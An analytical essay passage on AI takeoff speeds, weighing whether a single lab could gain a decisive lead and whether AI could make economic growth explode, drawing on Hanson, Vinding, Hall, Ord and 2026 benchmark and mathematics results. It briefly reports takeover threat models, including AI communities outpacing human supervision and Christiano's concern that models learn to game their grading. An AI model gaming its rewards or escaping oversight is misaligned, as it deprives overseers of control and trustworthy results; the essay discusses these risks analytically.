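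Evidence about today's laboratories helps in judging how well a newcomer would do, though it cannot refute a prediction about a method that nobody has built. Another comment on Sotala's review suggests that an existing network of AIs would already have made the easy improvements and could match the newcomer's speed. A simple method would also be easy to copy, so Byrnes's scenario requires that a lead of weeks or months be decisive.

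### How far apart the developers are

In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. In March every leading model scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of puzzle games. By November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent. Two competitors made these gains at about the same time, so the gains don't show one project pulling away.

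The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leading models. Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent.

The gap can be even shorter on a single research problem. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, which is computed from a square table of numbers in much the same way as the determinant, but without the minus signs. The proofs show that, unlike the determinant, the permanent cannot be computed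 with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. Anthropic's public lead lasted less than a day, though the companies may have found their proofs further apart, since a company with a finished proof might publish it only when a rival did.

A laboratory's lead in released models may be a poor guide to its lead in unreleased ones, because the leading laboratories keep stronger models private and outsiders cannot easily measure how far ahead these are. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that one of Anthropic's internal models settled the problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample.

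Hanson argued that a secretive project would lose the revenue it needed to grow. A laboratory can now avoid much of that loss by selling one model while using a better one for research. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026).

Fortune also reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. In a 2026 working paper, Moggi argues that the way companies now improve AI inherently requires such resources, and that this strengthens barriers to entry. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, agrees that the industry has only a few companies but calls it highly innovative. Both can be right, because a few companies can compete fiercely even when almost no one else can enter the market.

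High costs make it harder for a small project to take over the world with present methods. They also make it easier for a few large projects to outgrow everyone else, because rivals can copy their ideas but not use their chips. Similar scores show where developers stand, not how fast they are growing. Hanson's case would be much weaker if the gap between the leader and the others began to widen as AI did more of the research.

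### Ten thousand agents in one company

A mathematical result from September 2026 shows why it matters what "distributed" refers to. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, with the equations producing infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work for a person who works 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a mathematician's, but the figure gives some idea of how much work one company can do at once.

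Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, argued that AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a scientific community, before self-improvement could continue without limit. One mind, however fast, can become stuck in its own assumptions, whereas a community tries many and eventually finds some that fit. He expected this requirement to slow the takeoff. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was among the first skilled jobs that AI did well. The need for a community causes much less delay when a company can copy one capable system thousands of times.

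Multiple agents, all belonging to one owner, did the Navier–Stokes work. Vinding argues that great achievements come from many cooperating minds, but this does not imply that many firms or countries will share the power, because a single company can own all of the minds. Hanson's conclusion holds only if improvements spread between owners.

On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can blow up with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). OpenAI's rivals had gone further within eleven weeks. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, this is an example of the leaks that Hanson expected to keep competitors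 close together, whereas if OpenAI is right, two groups were near the same discovery.

Mathematicians publish their proofs, but a laboratory that found a much better way to train AI would have good reason to hide it. A lead in AI research could therefore last longer than a lead in mathematics.

### A takeoff by a community of AIs

A takeoff can also be fast without any single project winning. In an example that Hall calls "fanciful", 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their jobs, make 30,000 copies of it, and resign. Their former salaries pay for the computers. Hardware gets cheaper each year, and the AIs improve their own software at about the same rate. Hall gives no formula, but his figures fit

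*N(t) = 30,000 × e<sup>1.2t</sup>*,

where *N* is the number of human equivalents after *t* years, and hardware and software each contribute 0.6 to the exponent. After ten years *N* is about 4.9 billion, which Hall rounds to 5 billion. The doubling time is *ln 2 / 1.2*, or 0.58 years, which is just under seven months. The rounded totals give the same answer: 5 billion is about 167,000 times 30,000, and that takes 17.3 doublings in 120 months.

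Hall presents this rate as an upper bound and expects bottlenecks to keep growth below it. But he holds the rate constant while the research workforce grows more than 160,000-fold. If the extra researchers sped up progress more than the increasing difficulty of the work slowed it, the community would grow faster than his bound. Even at Hall's rate, a population of AIs the size of a small town would grow to more than half the size of humanity in a decade.

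Sotala used the same scenario to describe a collective takeoff, in which a community of AIs breaks away together. To an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, a job that seems to take another AI an hour would seem to take a human about six weeks. The AIs would therefore hire one another for mental work and turn to people mainly for physical goods. Sotala quotes a passage from "Engineering Utopia" in which Hall warned that new ideas could spread through such a community worldwide in minutes, too fast for people to supervise. For the people left behind, this might differ little from a FOOM, even though no single AI would have outgrown the others.

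A gradual takeoff gives people more warning and lets them test weaker systems first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* also notes the disadvantage that the outcome would depend mostly on competition among companies and governments, with nobody able to steer it. Drexler warns that widely available AI services could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build.

Christiano, whose "Takeoff speeds" is on Vinding's list, has never treated a gradual takeoff as safe or certain. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning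 to game the grading. This danger does not depend on one laboratory pulling ahead. If several laboratories train their models in similar ways, the same fault could appear in all of them, and competition between them would offer little protection.

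## Whether smarter machines would make growth explode

A takeoff shared by many firms and countries could still be explosively fast, and Hanson expects it to be. Vinding doubts even that, and he explains the disagreement with two simple models that he places at opposite ends of a spectrum.

Under Model 1, human cognitive ability is by far the main bottleneck to economic and technological progress, the input that limits progress however much the others improve. Machines overtake people at the skills that matter most for growth suddenly, perhaps in months or weeks, and the economy then doubles every few months or faster. Under Model 2, human cognition is one important bottleneck among many, alongside manufacturing and energy. Machines overtake people gradually, over many decades or even centuries, and growth roughly follows its existing trend.

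Vinding places Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom near Model 1, and Naam, Modis and the AI researcher François Chollet near Model 2. Hanson and Drexler fit neither model. Like supporters of Model 2, they expect progress to come from a whole economy of AI systems, but they think it will probably be explosive. Vinding's evidence about growth therefore challenges Hanson's view as much as Yudkowsky's.

### Slower growth with better computers

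The world economy grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. Over the same period, computers became far better than people at calculation and memory, and engineers came to depend on them. Vinding argues that if human cognition were the main bottleneck, growth should have sped up as machines took over more of the thinking.

Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, measures the slowdown in economic growth by doublings of the economy instead of years. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965, when it was growing by about 6 percent a year. Earlier in history, growth was always faster after three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations. He concludes that the fastest growth in human history may already be over, though he does not call this the most likely case.

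Hardware progress has slowed as well. According to Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the combined performance of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers grew exponentially until around 2013, then fell below that trend. By 2021, all 500 together were slower than the old trend implied for the single fastest machine. Many other technologies have little room left to improve. Electric pumps and motors are already about 90 percent efficient, and the best solar panels convert more than 40 percent of the light that reaches them.

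Vinding considers each of these facts weak evidence but relies on them together. The most important is the fall in economic growth, which has another possible explanation. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop weakened when richer societies began to have fewer children. If that is why growth slowed, the slowdown is little guide to how fast an economy would grow if it could manufacture researchers. Vinding answers that innovation per person has fallen too, and that American productivity growth has weakened for decades despite a rapid increase in the number of researchers.

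The efficiency limits are less persuasive. A motor that is 90 percent efficient can hardly be improved, but people can build more motors or invent something that makes a different kind of machine more useful. The ultimate limits are also far away. Vinding cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the best possible one-kilogram computer would outperform current ones by forty orders of magnitude. Doubling every two years would close that gap within 250 years, so growth in computing must end fairly soon by historical standards, but the gap still leaves ample room for an explosion.

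### How much a bottleneck holds back

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding imagines a million times as many agents suddenly working on better software. He argues that hardware production and energy would soon limit them, leaving them with the familiar task of expanding the whole economy.

A made-up example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that 80 percent of the work in a project runs 1,000 times faster and the other 20 percent, such as waiting for a factory to deliver a part, does not change. If *p* is the share of the work that speeds up and *s* is how many times faster it runs, the whole project runs

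*1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

times faster. With these numbers, the answer is 4.98. A project that used to take 100 days now takes about 20, nearly all of it spent waiting. Even infinitely fast machines would only bring the total to five times.

| Share of the work that runs 1,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 5 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times |
| 95 percent | 20 times |
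| 99 percent | 91 times |
| 100 percent | 1,000 times |

The first row supports Vinding, but the last two are a problem for his use of history. Automating the first 80 percent of the work makes the project five times faster, and automating the last 20 percent makes it another 200 times faster. We would therefore expect decades of superhuman calculation without an explosion, whether or not one came at the end. The example also assumes that nobody can get around the slow part, but in practice a company can often redesign a product to avoid a slow step, or build a second factory.

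Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes a different argument against Model 1. He argues that the case for self-improving machines quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on unsupported growth assumptions. One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. An online *Summary* of the paper gives the example of computer chips, whose capacity kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry put far more money and people into research. By one leading estimate, research productivity fell eighteen-fold. This is good evidence that a fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress, but weaker evidence about AI, because the number of AI researchers would not be fixed.

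### Workers that a factory can build

A commenter on Vinding's essay accepted nearly everything in Model 2, including that cognition may be one bottleneck among many and that machines may overtake people gradually, but still expected growth to explode. The commenter argued that people are still the best available workers for many tasks, and an economy can't quickly make more of them. A new worker takes about 20 years to raise and train, and works around eight hours a day. Once machines can do the same tasks, investors can add workers in days by buying more machines. More output pays for more machines, which produce more ideas and more output. The machines needn't be more efficient than today's, because companies could build more chip factories and open more mines.

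Erdil and Besiroglu, economists of AI at the research group Epoch, developed a similar argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), where they ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold. The first of their three reasons to think it could is that a scalable AI workforce would restore increasing returns to scale. If an economy doubles its factories and its workers, it can roughly double its output without new ideas. If some of the extra workers are researchers, their discoveries raise output further. Today the number of human workers grows slowly, so extra factories soon run short of people to operate them.

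Vinding replied that machines have been replacing people at the frontier of growth for decades, in areas such as calculation and manufacturing, while growth fell by almost half. He saw no reason why the next replacements should have a different effect. He also doubted that companies could scale up hardware at unprecedented rates once efficiency gains ran out, because each addition would cost more than people are used to. The number of industrial robots was growing by about 12 percent a year. At that rate, companies would eventually build more robots in one year than had existed 20 years earlier, but the economy would not explode.

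The commenter thought current robot sales were the wrong guide to future use. When a new technology improves faster than an old one, its use jumps once it becomes the better choice. Someone in 1975, for example, would have learned little about the future of personal computers from their recent growth. Vinding answered that there would be no jump if machines overtook people one task at a time and companies adopted them at the same pace.

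The commenter has the stronger argument on the main point. Many bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if machines can work on all of them, and past automation always left people doing a large share of the work. But the commenter agreed that falling growth rates are real evidence for Vinding's view, and that more hardware would not be enough without new ideas. The argument also does little to show how fast an explosion would be. Mines, power stations and chip factories take time to build, so an explosion that depends on them would probably take years rather than the weeks of a FOOM.

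### When research feeds on itself

AI research might escape some of these delays, because much of it is software. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a Forethought paper of August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord begins with an equation that economists often use for such a loop:

*dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>*

Here *A* is the capability of AI, *t* is time, *k* is a constant, and *r* measures how strongly today's capability speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *kA<sup>r − 1</sup>*. If *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as AI improves. With *r* at 1.2, for example, each doubling of capability raises the growth rate by 15 percent. If *r* is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate. If *r* is less than 1, the growth rate falls as AI improves, by 13 percent with each doubling when *r* is 0.8.

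In one version of the model, *A* is how efficiently AI uses its hardware, and the amount of hardware stays fixed. Better efficiency then lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and

*r = 1 + λ − β*.

The first effect, *λ*, is how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, allowing for duplicated work. The second, *β*, is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if *λ* is larger than *β*. Thorstad's evidence about chips suggests that *β* is large, while Vinding's commenter was in effect pointing out that *λ* exists. Limited hardware could also stop the loop, because researchers need computing power to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion in software alone.

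When *r* is greater than 1, the equation implies that capability rises to infinity by a definite date, which appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, but recent models treat all growth faster than exponential as heading towards such an asymptote. He shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI company has to design, train and test each new system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time.

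If each round takes six months, only two fit into a year, so capability is still finite at the end of the year, however large the improvements are. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds keep getting shorter, as they do for Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers, who run on the chips they design and finish each new chip in half the time of the one before. An infinite number of rounds then fits into a limited time, and even small improvements could add up without limit. The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time is still infinite and there is no asymptote.

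Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a lower limit. An AI might improve the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the most advanced method of making chips could take decades.

Ord thinks it plausible that AI would grow exponentially at the pace of human research, speed up as machines took over the work, grow exponentially again at a much higher rate, and then level off. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he says that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, although he still finds one credible.

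Generation time is a bottleneck of the kind Vinding has in mind, since no amount of intelligence removes it entirely. But it rules out much less than Model 2 does. Ord's argument rules out growth that reaches infinity, but still allows growth to be faster than exponential for a while. He also warns that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without an explosion, each year would bring a decade of progress.

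### Vinding's forecasts

The computing power used in the largest AI training runs grew exponentially from 2012 to 2018. In 2021, Vinding wrote that this growth "does not appear to have continued after 2018". By 2023 he had dropped that claim. In an appendix to his essay on the two models, he cited an estimate that the computing power for training large language models was growing about 750-fold every two years, or 27-fold a year, and argued only that growth rates had declined.

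In the appendix, which he last updated in September 2024, Vinding also forecast that the relative growth in the capabilities of large AI models would probably slow within a few years. He gave three reasons: training costs could not keep rising at the old rate, computer memory was improving more slowly than processors, and developers would soon run out of high-quality text, probably before 2026.

The forecast has turned out badly. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a year later models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. In 2026 AI systems moved on to research problems such as Navier–Stokes and VP ≠ VNP, and the best score on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1 percent to 79 percent in eight months. Costs did not stop progress either. The price of a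 given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than hardware has improved, which counts against Vinding's view that software progress largely follows hardware progress.

"Relative growth" in capability is hard to measure, and Ord notes that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. Still, going from school contests to famous open problems in little more than a year is hard to call a slowdown. This happened partly because developers found a way around the shortage of text. According to Ord, much recent progress has come from training models on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Vinding had allowed for such a workaround but thought a slowdown more likely.

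Vinding's economic forecast looks much better. In 2023 he gave a less than 10 percent chance that American or world output would more than double by 2027. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, which he gave as the recent trend, the world economy would grow about 9 percent in three years and would then have to grow another 83 percent in the fourth to double. Anyone who expected ordinary growth would have made the same prediction, so its success is weak evidence about how AI affects the economy in the longer run.

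Large gains in ability may also take a long time to show up in output. Suppose that writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and that AI makes it three times faster. By the bottleneck formula, a software company could then release only about 29 percent more programs, because testing, reviewing and deciding what to build would take as long as before. Mathematics has fewer such steps. Cognition was the main bottleneck in mathematics, because a proof needs no factory or customers and a computer can check it.

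Vinding also gives a probability of less than 20 percent that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year. This forecast has no deadline, so nobody can score it yet. The threshold is also very high, since even growth of 30 percent a year, the tenfold acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu consider, would double the economy only every 2.6 years. Vinding could therefore be right to doubt a doubling in under a year even if growth rose far above its old trend and Model 2 was wrong.
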